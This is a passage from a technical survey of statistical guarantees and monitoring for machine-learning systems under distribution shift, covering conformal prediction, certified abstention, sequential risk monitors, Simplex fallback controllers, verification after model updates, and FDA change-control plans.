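With a starting level of 0.05, the right-hand side is 191/T. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate could still be 19 percentage points above the target, but after 10,000 cases the difference is at most 1.9 points. A larger step size tightens the limit and speeds up the response to a shift, but makes the set size fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks with a coverage target of 90 percent. They show four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the target. A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adds bounds for shorter periods and adjusts to shifts whose size changes over time.

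The guarantee covers the long-run average, not any single case. A method could meet it by returning every possible answer for 95 images out of 100 and no answer for the other five. The misses could also all happen at night. Another limitation is that the threshold can adjust only after the correct answer is known. The National Academies point out that a self-driving car can observe where other road users actually went within a few seconds of predicting their paths. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, during which the threshold cannot adjust.

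### Labels needed for every class

Overall coverage can hide failures on some kinds of cases even when the calibration data come from the new conditions. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a simulation in which 10 percent of the target cases had become harder to label. Ordinary conformal sets reached 90 percent coverage overall but fell short on the harder cases.

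One response is to set a separate threshold for each class, using only calibration cases from that class. These thresholds remain valid under label shift because the distribution of inputs within each class does not change. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, tested them under other shifts with a target of 90 percent. Each pair in the table gives the figure for one shared threshold, then the figure for separate thresholds. All thresholds were set using source data.

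| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Coverage of worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% / 88.1% | 69.9% / 77.2% | 3.9 / 4.7 |
| Human actions, different sensor dataset | 5 | 50.1% / 49.4% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 83.8% / 82.4% | 38.7% / 66.9% | 2.6 / 3.6 |
| Office objects, clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% / 97.4% | 19.2% / 86.4% | 1.6 / 3.3 |
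| Everyday objects, sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% / 94.5% | 45.6% / 61.7% | 4.9 / 13.9 |

For office objects, one class had only 19.2 percent coverage, although overall coverage was well above the target. Separate thresholds helped greatly there but made almost no difference on the other sensor dataset, and the source thresholds alone gave no advance sign of this difference.

Han and colleagues prove that unlabelled target data cannot solve the problem in general. In the example of the snow-covered shapes, a method without labels usually has to include "pedestrian" in the set for each shape in case they are pedestrians. If they are posts, this only makes the sets larger. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, obtain guarantees by calibrating on the model's own guesses, but they assume a limit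 on how far each class has shifted, and their sets are also larger.

The alternative is to label target examples of every class. Han and colleagues want all the class thresholds to be valid at once with a confidence of 1 − δ. For K classes and a target coverage of 90 percent, their method can set a finite threshold for a class only if its number of labelled examples, m, satisfies

0.9^m ≤ δ/(2K)

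The left-hand side is the probability that all m scores fall within the lowest 90 percent of the class's scores, in which case even the highest one would be too low a threshold. With 60 classes and δ = 0.05, m must be at least 74, or 4,440 labels in total. With 345 classes, it must be at least 91, or 31,395 labels.

These numbers make the thresholds finite but not accurate. On the 60 human actions, sets based on 79 examples per class were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds, which lack the joint guarantee. With 149 examples, they were still 2.25 times as large. Bringing every threshold within ε of its ideal value requires a number of labels per class proportional to (log K)/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. Han and colleagues prove that no method using fixed numbers of examples per class can improve on this rate in the worst case.

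Rare classes increase the number of labels needed if developers label cases as they arrive instead of choosing equal numbers from each class. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59 percent of the thresholds were still infinite after 31,395 cases had been labeled.

### Certifying a system that may decline

A system can abstain when its prediction set contains two or more answers, but conformal coverage does not directly limit the error rate among the cases it does answer. If a system with 95 percent coverage returns a single answer for 60 percent of cases and all its misses are among these, then 8.3 percent of its single answers are wrong.

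Selective prediction limits this error rate directly. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, certify a confidence threshold in the following way:

1. Using planning data, fix a list of thresholds from strict to permissive.
2. On fresh labelled cases, compute the exact binomial limit on the error rate among the cases that the strictest threshold lets through.
3. If the limit is low enough, move to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, decline every case.

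The chance of obtaining a certificate depends on how many answered cases are available and how far the true error rate is below the allowed limit. Suppose at least 90 percent of answers must be correct, the certificate may be wrong 5 percent of the time, and the true error rate is 5 percent. With 179 answered cases, the system passes if it makes at most 11 errors, which happens about 80 percent of the time. Certifying 50 groups at once, each with the same 80 percent chance of passing, takes 450 answered cases per group. If the true error rate is 9 percent, so that the system barely meets the requirement, each group needs 13,407.

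Priye and colleagues studied shift using five models that sort customer requests into 150 categories, with 30 repetitions for each model. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they belong to none of the categories. The target was 90 percent precision, where precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30 percent of traffic, the old policy's precision fell to 75.3 percent. Reweighting with the exact change in frequency raised precision to 93.5 percent, but the system then answered only 45.5 percent of requests. (The study calls this share "coverage", which has a different meaning in conformal prediction.) With estimated weights, the system answered 68.7 percent of requests, but its precision was 86.7 percent, below the target.

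The experiments simulated concept shift by turning some confident correct answers into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. At a severity of 5 percent, after recalibration with new labels, the system answered 51.7 percent of inputs with 91.3 percent precision. At 10 percent, no repetition produced a certificate, so the system declined every input. A monitor that labelled 5 percent of the traffic detected a 2.5 percent shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3 percent of the time.

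*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared abstention methods for language models that choose from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a support request. It tested each of two models 27 times, with three training runs for each of nine kinds of shifted data. The target was an error rate of at most 10 percent among the answers given.

| Rule for answering | Small model: tests over target | Small model: share answered | Larger model: tests over target | Larger model: share answered |
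|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set contains one option | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Certified threshold on highest probability | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Certified threshold on learned risk score | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |

The learned score also uses the gap between the two most probable options and the number of options. With the same certification method, it produced fewer failures than using the highest probability as the score, so the choice of score matters as well as the threshold. Neither certificate is guaranteed to hold on shifts absent from the calibration data. On two of the shifted datasets, even among the 5 percent of answers in which the small model was most confident, 30 to 60 percent were wrong.

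### Guarantees with little practical value

A system can reach 100 percent coverage by always returning every possible answer, or avoid all errors by never answering. Some tested methods came close to this. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, one method covered every case under the hardest shift on a ship-engine dataset, but its intervals were twice as wide as the data's full range. When Saeed and colleagues lowered the permitted error rate to 5 percent, their full system recorded no failures on the small model because it declined every shifted case.

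Whether a large set is useful depends on the decision. "Pedestrian or cyclist" is enough for a car that has to brake for either, but "pedestrian or no pedestrian" rules nothing out. How often a system can usefully refuse depends on the capacity of whoever takes over. With an answered share of 45.5 percent, staff would have to handle 545 of every 1,000 customer requests, which a company might manage if it had planned for it. A driver who has to take over at every second junction gains little from the automation.

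Raising the required precision can sharply reduce the share of cases a system answers. Priye and colleagues also certified an AI agent's tool calls (requests to run other software), 83 percent of which were correct. At a target precision of 70 percent, the agent could make all of its calls without review. That share fell to 79 percent at a target of 80 percent, and to 17 percent at a target of 90 percent. When each of four categories of tool call needed its own certificate at the 90 percent target, the share was 9 percent.

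## Monitoring a deployed system

A certificate obtained before deployment is valid only while its assumptions hold, so operators also need to monitor the system in use. An input monitor checks whether new images resemble the data the certificate is based on. An outcome monitor compares the system's answers with correct labels and checks whether the error rate has passed a limit. A system safety monitor checks the state of the vehicle itself, for example whether it still has room to stop.

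### What each monitor measures

Input monitors need no labels and can react to a single image. Many use out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that lie outside the operational design domain or differ from what the model learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, whereas a rare European sign lies inside it but appears in so few training images that the network may not have learned it. A monitor that checks only the vehicle's location would catch the Chinese sign and miss the rare European one. Dietterich points out that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

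Other input monitors compare a window of recent images with the old data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), two monitoring tools generally detected a shift more often as the window grew, but a larger window takes longer to fill.

An alarm that a model's inputs have changed does not show whether its accuracy has changed. The cause of the input change may be a new population or a fault in the data pipeline, such as software that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both kinds of change on older labelled data to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would help. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

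System safety monitors can give early warnings by checking lesser claims that support the critical one, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) suggest in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. For example, if a car must not hit pedestrians, engineers can count how often it comes within a metre of one. Too many violations by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, while too many across the fleet suggest a design flaw. Such counts can still miss dangerous events. Dietterich describes a car that stays two metres from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way, so no violation is logged.

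### Why a daily test produces false alarms

Suppose an operator labels some images every day and applies an ordinary statistical test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. Pooling all labels since the start makes this chance grow more slowly, but a false alarm is still certain eventually.

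*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems that use language models as judges. A rolling version of an ordinary test raised false alarms on 75 percent of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another. A sequential test, designed for continuous checking, raised them on about 3 percent.

The operator could instead divide the 5 percent among the days. One standard division gives day i a share proportional to 1/i², which leaves day 100 with a false-alarm allowance of about three in a million. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because tests on overlapping data largely repeat each other and do not need separate allowances.

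### Betting against the limit

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a statistic that behaves like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the error rate is above a limit ε. After t labels, the wealth is

M_t = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × … × (1 + λ_t(z_t − ε))

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the stake, chosen before each label arrives. With a limit of 3 percent and a stake of 0.344, every error multiplies the wealth by 1.333 and every correct answer multiplies it by 0.990. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. The false-alarm guarantee follows in three steps:

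1. If the error rate is at most 3 percent, no bet is favourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1.
2. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If this happened with a probability above 1/20, the expected wealth would exceed 1, which step 1 rules out.
3. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 percent, however often the operator looks.

The same game gives a confidence sequence, a series of confidence limits that all hold simultaneously with a stated probability. The gambler bets separately against each possible error rate, and the operator rules out a rate once the wealth from betting against it reaches 20. The lowest remaining rate is a lower limit on the true error rate, and with 95 percent probability this limit never exceeds the true rate.

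### An alarm for harmful shifts only

Many shifts do no damage, and unnecessary alarms are expensive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm only when the risk has risen by more than a chosen tolerance:

1. From labelled source data, compute an upper limit U on the source risk that fails with probability at most δ_S.
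2. As labels arrive from the new conditions, update a lower limit L on the target risk, using a confidence sequence that fails with probability at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, the method can raise an alarm only if one of the two limits is wrong. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T. The proof assumes a bounded loss and independent cases but nothing about the type of shift. When conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began.

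In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted handwritten digits and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit within the image consistently triggered the alarm, although this distortion looks the mildest to a person. In another experiment, they monitored the coverage of prediction sets on foggy photographs with a tolerance of 5 points, and only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

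They also tested conformal test martingales, which are betting statistics designed to detect any departure from exchangeability. The martingales behaved similarly under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a weighted version from 2025 adapts to mild covariate shifts and reacts to harmful ones.

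### From 2 to 4 percent

The pedestrian detector's source error rate is at most 2.25 percent with 95 percent confidence. With a tolerance of 0.75 percentage points, the alarm limit is 3 percent. Suppose the true error rate in the new city is 4 percent from the first day.

With the stake given above, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of kl(0.04‖0.03), or about 0.00156, per label. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the expected detection time by dividing ln(1/δ) by this growth rate. For δ = 0.05, this gives about 1,900 labels, compared with about 530 without a tolerance. If the error rate rose only to 3.5 percent, detection would take about 7,300 labels even with the best stake.

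Detection takes much longer if the rise follows a long period of low error. After 10,000 labels at an error rate of 2 percent, the gambler has lost so much that reaching 20 would take about 30,000 more labels at 4 percent. The average error rate since the start would take 10,000 more labels at 4 percent to reach 3 percent.

*Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to start a new test at every label and raise an alarm when any test reaches the threshold. This changes the guarantee, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a classical result that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ labels. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average of only 20 labels before a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 100,000 increases the guaranteed average to 100,000 labels,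 but also increases the detection time to about 7,400 labels.

The table converts these figures into days.

| Labels per day | Rise at the start, no tolerance | Rise at the start, limit of 3% | Rise after a good period, limit of 3%, restarted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 days | 38 days | 148 days |
| 200 | 3 days | 10 days | 37 days |
| 1,000 | half a day | 2 days | 7 days |

If the detector processes 100,000 images a day, a delay of 10 days means about 20,000 more errors than at the old rate.

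### Monitoring with few or no labels

Later methods try to shorten the delay or reduce the need for labels. Timans and colleagues monitor the current risk instead of the average since the start, and adjust the size of each bet based on recent results. In their tests on outlier detection and prediction sets, their method had shorter delays than other betting methods with the same false-alarm guarantee.

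In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use another model to label most of the data. They estimate the risk from these synthetic labels, then correct the estimate by the average difference between the results from true and synthetic labels on a small labelled sample. The correction removes the bias no matter how poor the synthetic labels are, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds, although poor labels make the estimate noisier.

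The tests used one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step, with a false-alarm probability of 25 percent allowed. In an image test, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. For a language model answering questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the older method. These gains were modest, and a more accurate labelling model increased them.

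Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, use no new labels. They study models that keep adjusting their own weights to unlabelled data. Such models can collapse to almost zero accuracy without any visible sign. Their monitor counts answers with high uncertainty. If 3 percent of the old cases were uncertain but correct, and 9 percent of the new cases are uncertain, the estimated error rate is at least about 6 percent. This assumes that the share of uncertain but correct answers has not grown by more than the share of confident errors. The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when a model becomes confidently wrong. It never raised one in Zhang and colleagues' image test with gradually increasing noise.

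Sequential tests are unreliable when their assumptions don't hold. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) applied a restarted betting test to 135 runs of self-adapting models on clean data. The test assumed exchangeable data, but the adaptation broke that assumption. Even with a threshold of 10,000, every run produced at least 193 alarms.

### Switching to a simple controller

An outcome monitor needs days of labels, so it cannot prevent an individual collision. An operator can respond to its alarm by restricting the detector to daytime use or withdrawing it. Preventing a collision requires a system safety monitor that acts within a fraction of a second.

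The Simplex architecture, which engineers originally developed for safely testing new controllers, provides such a monitor. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. The learned controller can then be arbitrarily bad without making the vehicle unsafe, provided that engineers establish the following:

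- **Recovery.** The safe controller keeps the vehicle safe from every state in a stated set.
- **Timely switching.** The monitor hands over control before the vehicle can leave this set, whatever the learned controller does before the next check.
- **Measurement and timing.** Errors in measured position and speed, and delays in computing and switching, stay within the limits assumed in the other two proofs.

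For example, a car might be travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The safe controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and 0.3 seconds can pass between a check and the next chance to brake. The learned controller might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during those 0.3 seconds, in which case the car would need 25.7 metres to stop, compared with 23.3 metres if it held its speed until braking. The monitor must therefore switch to the safe controller if the free distance is less than 25.7 metres plus an allowance for measurement error. For more complicated motion, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability analysis, which calculates the vehicle's possible future states during operation.

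The calculation can be no more accurate than the measured distance. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish guards that rely on machine learning from those that do not. A drone that must stay within a block of airspace can have a strongly assured guard, because conventional navigation can determine its position and conventional guidance can turn it back. A car's guard, however, has to locate pedestrians. If it uses the same detector as the learned controller and the detector misses a pedestrian, the guard will also treat the road as clear.

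Separate sensors and simpler software can help, but their coverage is limited. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking prevented some rear-end collisions but gave no protection when cars crossed paths at an intersection. They also warn against multiplying failure rates. If two systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in 100 million, but a scene that causes one to fail may well cause the other to fail.

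Switching to the emergency backup unnecessarily can also be dangerous, because the backup may brake abruptly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting an intermediate safety system, similar to those in nuclear plants, between the learned controller and the backup. The intermediate system might change lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, so that the backup rarely has to brake hard.

### Late labels and missed alarms

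Podkopaev and Ramdas's method still controls false alarms when labels arrive late, but the wait adds to the detection delay. If a hospital receives 200 correct diagnoses a day, each after a 90-day wait, its alarm for the same rise from 2 to 4 percent at the start of monitoring would come after about 100 days. Anyone who relies on the monitor in a safety argument has to show that the harm during those 100 days is acceptable, or that another safeguard limits it.

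If staff review and label only the images in which the detector reported a pedestrian, they will not find the pedestrians it missed in the other images. The labelled sample therefore has to include randomly chosen images in which the detector reported none.

Learning during use can also hide a change from a system's monitors. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), self-updating classifiers absorbed 98.6 percent of the temporary rise in errors after a shift, so monitors that track the error rate could miss the shift. The low error rate may be genuine, but the operator does not learn that conditions have changed or that the model needs to be reassessed.

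The false-alarm guarantee does not limit missed alarms. Timans and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects a violation that persists, but detection can take a very long time. In the example with a limit of 3 percent, roughly a third of detectors with an error rate of 4 percent would still have triggered no alarm after 1,900 labels, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the error rate is acceptable.

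The operator can obtain positive evidence by reversing the bets so that correct answers increase the wealth. If the true error rate is 2 percent, showing that it is below 3 percent takes about 1,500 labels. Timans and colleagues note that such a conclusion applies to future cases only if the distribution stays the same.

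## Guarantees for systems that keep learning

When a monitor shows that the detector's error rate has risen, the obvious repair is to train it on images from the new city. Training changes the detector's weights, so neither the old proof nor the old test result applies to the repaired detector.

Systems learn after deployment in several ways. In periodic retraining, developers train a new version offline and then replace the old one. The weights stay fixed between releases, so developers may have weeks to check the new version. In continual learning, the system trains on a sequence of tasks or datasets, often when the earlier data are no longer available. The new training can destroy earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In reinforcement learning during operation, the system learns by trial and error, so a bad trial can cause an accident.

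### Why an update voids a guarantee

The output of the network y = x − 2ReLU(x) never exceeds 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. If an update changes the weight from 2 to 1.9, this property still holds. If the update changes it to 0.4, y reaches 0.6 at x = 1 and the property fails. The original proof applies only to a weight of 2, so it doesn't cover either updated network.

If developers change the detector because of its result on the 10,000 test images, the usual margin of error no longer holds when they test the updated detector on the same images.

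### Verifying again with less work

A branch-and-bound verifier spends much of its time searching for useful ways to split the problem. IVAN, the program introduced in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), saves the splits from the old proof and starts the new one from them. In the small network, the proof splits the inputs at x = 0. With a weight of 1.9, the same split works immediately, because y equals x on one side and −0.9x on the other. IVAN also drops splits that helped little the first time.

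IVAN was tested on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons after their weights were rounded to 16 or 8 bits. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, verification time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. The speedup shrank as the weight changes grew. With random changes of 2 percent to every weight, IVAN was faster on all five image networks, but with changes of 10 percent it was slower on four of them.

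These savings are useful to a team that repeatedly verifies a small network, but they do little for networks that are too large to verify at all. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times from recording which combinations of splits an earlier run ruled out. However, the method applies to a series of related questions about the same network, not to a network whose weights have changed.

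A proof can also allow for small updates in advance. Suppose the weight w in the small network can take any value from 1.9 to 2.1. Then y = (1 − w)x is negative for every positive x, so the property holds throughout this range. The developers need a new proof only if an update moves the weight outside it.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, applied this idea to a network that predicts human movement and keeps adapting to new data. It has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The average checking time fell from 11.6 to 0.4 seconds when the verifier reused old splits and replaced each weight with a small interval. When only the last layer changed, the time fell from 11.4 to 0.12 seconds. The proofs covered about 93 percent of the input set, almost the same share as without the shortcuts. But each update was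 tiny, changing a layer's weights by at most about 0.0005. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bounds, so the verifier proves less.

For changes to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues calculate how large an update can be while the old splits still prove the property. Suppose the old proof shows that the correct class scores at least 0.5 higher than any other, and the vector entering the last layer has Euclidean length at most 10. The old splits still work if the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is at most 0.5/(10√2), or about 0.035.

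### Keeping updates inside a safe region

Instead of checking each update, developers can restrict training to weights that they have already certified. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a requirement, such as an error rate of at most 5 percent on the old task.
2. Give every weight an interval around its current value. Together, these intervals form a box.
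3. Use interval arithmetic to find the worst performance on old examples that any weights in the box could produce. Enlarge the box as far as the requirement allows.
4. Train on new data with any method. After each step, move every weight that has left its interval back to the nearest end.

The guarantee holds for any new data, even data chosen by an attacker. Extending it to unseen cases from the old distribution requires a margin for chance, such as the Hoeffding margin. A single margin can cover every model in the box, and so any number of updates, if developers choose the box without using the test cases and count a test case as an error whenever some weights in the box could get it wrong.

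The restriction can prevent the network from learning the new task. In one experiment, a network that had learned two handwritten digits had to learn two more without forgetting the first two. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the new digits was 20 percent. Using a sample of the new digits to decide which weights to leave free raised this accuracy to 73 percent on average, with 82.5 percent of the weights fixed.

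Interval bounds also loosen with depth, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In the tests on CIFAR-10 photographs and on text, the updates changed only a final linear layer. *SHIELD* (2025) similarly gives a condition on the size of an update that preserves certified robustness on earlier tasks.

None of these guarantees covers the new task. The requirement limits errors only in the old city, so the developers still have to measure performance in the new one.

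### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning during operation, the actions taken while learning must be safe too. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several models of how a vehicle and its surroundings might behave. Each model comes with a control rule and a computer-checked proof that the rule is safe if the model is accurate. The learner then repeats three steps:

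1. Choose among the actions that are safe under every remaining model.
2. Observe what happens, and discard any model that the observation contradicts.
3. Learn from the reward.

For example, engineers may know only that a car's brakes slow it by 4, 6 or 8 metres per second squared. From 15 metres per second, the car would need 28.1, 18.8 or 14.1 metres to stop. The controller first plans for the longest distance. If it brakes gently enough to be safe under all three models and the measurements fit only the second model, it can plan with 18.8 metres from then on.

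Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the initial models is accurate and some action is always safe under every remaining model. On ice, the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and would then need 56 metres to stop. None of the three models allows for this, so the guarantee would not apply.

Engineers can expand the initial set of models with what Fulton and Platzer call verification-preserving model updates, which change a model and its proof together. One such update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, increases the controller's safety margin accordingly and adjusts the proof. In a simulated cruise control with an unknown acceleration error, their method had no safety violations. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that used a single model.

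*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts an agent's weights instead of filtering its actions. In Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. Engineers label every move that could lead straight into a hole. The method then finds a box of weights for which the agent's most probable move is safe on every square next to a hole.

The calculation uses the combined probability of the safe moves. If a square has two safe moves, their combined probability must exceed two thirds. At least one of them then has a probability above one third, and the unsafe moves together have less than one third, so the most probable move is safe.

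The table shows results from ten training runs in which the agent learned one 4 × 4 lake and then adapted to another with holes in different places. Elastic weight consolidation, a common method, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

| Method of updating | Old lake: squares next to holes with a safe move | Old lake: crossings without a fall | New lake: success |
|---|---|---|---|
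| Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On an 8 × 8 lake grid, SafeAdapt stayed safe in the old environment but did slightly worse in the new one. The proof covers only the old lake, so the agent can still fall into holes while learning the new one. The proof also requires a finite list of states with a label for every move, which nobody can write for street images.

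### Reusing a test set

Most networks are too large for these proofs, so developers test each new version instead. But every result they see can influence the next version, and after enough attempts, a version may pass because it suits those particular test cases.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models* (2019) calculates how many labels are needed to allow for this. The reasoning extends the correction for testing several models at once. Suppose developers test 100 versions in turn and learn only whether each one passed. The second version can depend on one result, so there are two possible second versions. There are four possible third versions, and so on, for a total of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 possible versions. A bound that holds for all of them at once holds for whichever ones the developers actually build. For M possible models, n test cases and a failure probability of δ, the Hoeffding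 margin is

√(ln(M/δ) / 2n)

The table applies this to 10,000 test cases with δ = 0.05.

| How developers use the test set | Possible models | Margin, percentage points | Limit after 2% observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one model | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2% |
| Test 100 models fixed in advance | 100 | 1.95 | 3.95% |
| Test up to 100 successive models, stopping at the first failure | 100 | 1.95 | 3.95% |
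| Test 100 successive models, seeing each pass or fail | 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 | 6.0 | 8.0% |
| Test 100 successive models, seeing each exact error count | about 10³⁹⁶ | 21.4 | 23.4% |

Stopping at the first failure keeps the margin small because each version can be tested only after an unbroken series of passes, so there are only 100 possible models. After a failure, the developers need a new test set. Revealing exact error counts makes the margin much larger because each result could take any of 10,001 values.

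These margins are worst-case limits. Developers who do not deliberately exploit the results will usually overfit much less, but a guarantee that assumes nothing about how they use the results must include the full margin. Restoring a margin of 1.2 points for 100 versions with pass-or-fail results would take about 241,000 labelled cases.

The 2019 paper describes software that manages this process. Users specify a condition, such as an accuracy gain of at least two percentage points, and the software calculates how many labels they need. It raises an alarm when the test set has been used too often, and the developers can then use the old test cases for development. The software can also send results to someone outside the development team, so that the results cannot influence the next version.

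For a margin of one percentage point and 99.99 percent confidence, the basic formula requires 46,000 labels for one model, 63,000 for 32 models fixed in advance and 156,000 for 32 models chosen after each result. The paper reduces the requirement by up to a factor of 100 for some common conditions. One reason is that two versions of a model often give the same answer. If they differ on only 1,000 of 10,000 images, labels for those 1,000 are enough to determine which version made fewer errors on the whole set.

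An existing test set from the old city can confirm that an update has not made the detector worse there, but measuring the detector's performance in the new city requires a test set from that city.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators face a related problem. If every update to a medical device needs a new application, manufacturers may leave an outdated model in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore allows them to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe:

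- the planned modifications,
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan describes without a new application for each one. The guidance covers the three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to an existing one, De Novo review for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the highest-risk devices.

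A plan for software that detects pneumonia might allow retraining every three months on images from listed scanners, require each version to pass a stated test, and explain how hospitals would return to the previous version if problems appeared. Extending the software to another disease would probably fall outside such a plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission and which labelling and quality-system duties apply.

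The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a first final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version dates from August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities.

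Authorising a plan means approving a procedure, so any assurance about later versions depends on the tests in the plan. If a manufacturer tests 100 successive versions on the same 10,000 cases and sees whether each one passes, the margin is 6 percentage points instead of 1.2. The plan can prevent this by fixing the number of updates and the rules for using the test set before the first update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest using their certified boxes as another kind of evidence, because the boxes limit errors on the old task before anyone has seen the new training data.

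### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

The US defence research agency DARPA started its *Assured Autonomy* programme from the observation that existing methods assume a system stops learning once it is deployed. The goal was "continual assurance", in which engineers provide provisional assurance at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that assurance during operation as the system and its environment change. The programme focused on military autonomous vehicles, but DARPA intended the tools to be useful elsewhere and has a public website for them.

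A team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota worked on new verification methods for learned components, automatically generated monitors, and limits on how a component may adapt during operation. It also worked on computer-checkable safety arguments that cover both the system's design and its behaviour in use.

In the first phase, the team demonstrated a monitor on Boeing's Deep Taxi, a platform for autonomous aircraft taxiing. When the team simulated a defect in the learned component, the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The demonstration supports using monitors with a safe fallback, as in the Simplex architecture, but it is much weaker evidence that engineers can renew a guarantee after a component has learned something new.

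### When a system affects its own data

A system's decisions can determine which data it later learns from. Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 10 percent. In one group, the true risk is 5 percent, but 3 of the first 20 borrowers default. The chance of at least 3 defaults is about 8 percent. The model now estimates the group's risk at 15 percent, so the bank stops lending to the group. It then receives no new repayment data from the group, so retraining cannot correct the estimate.

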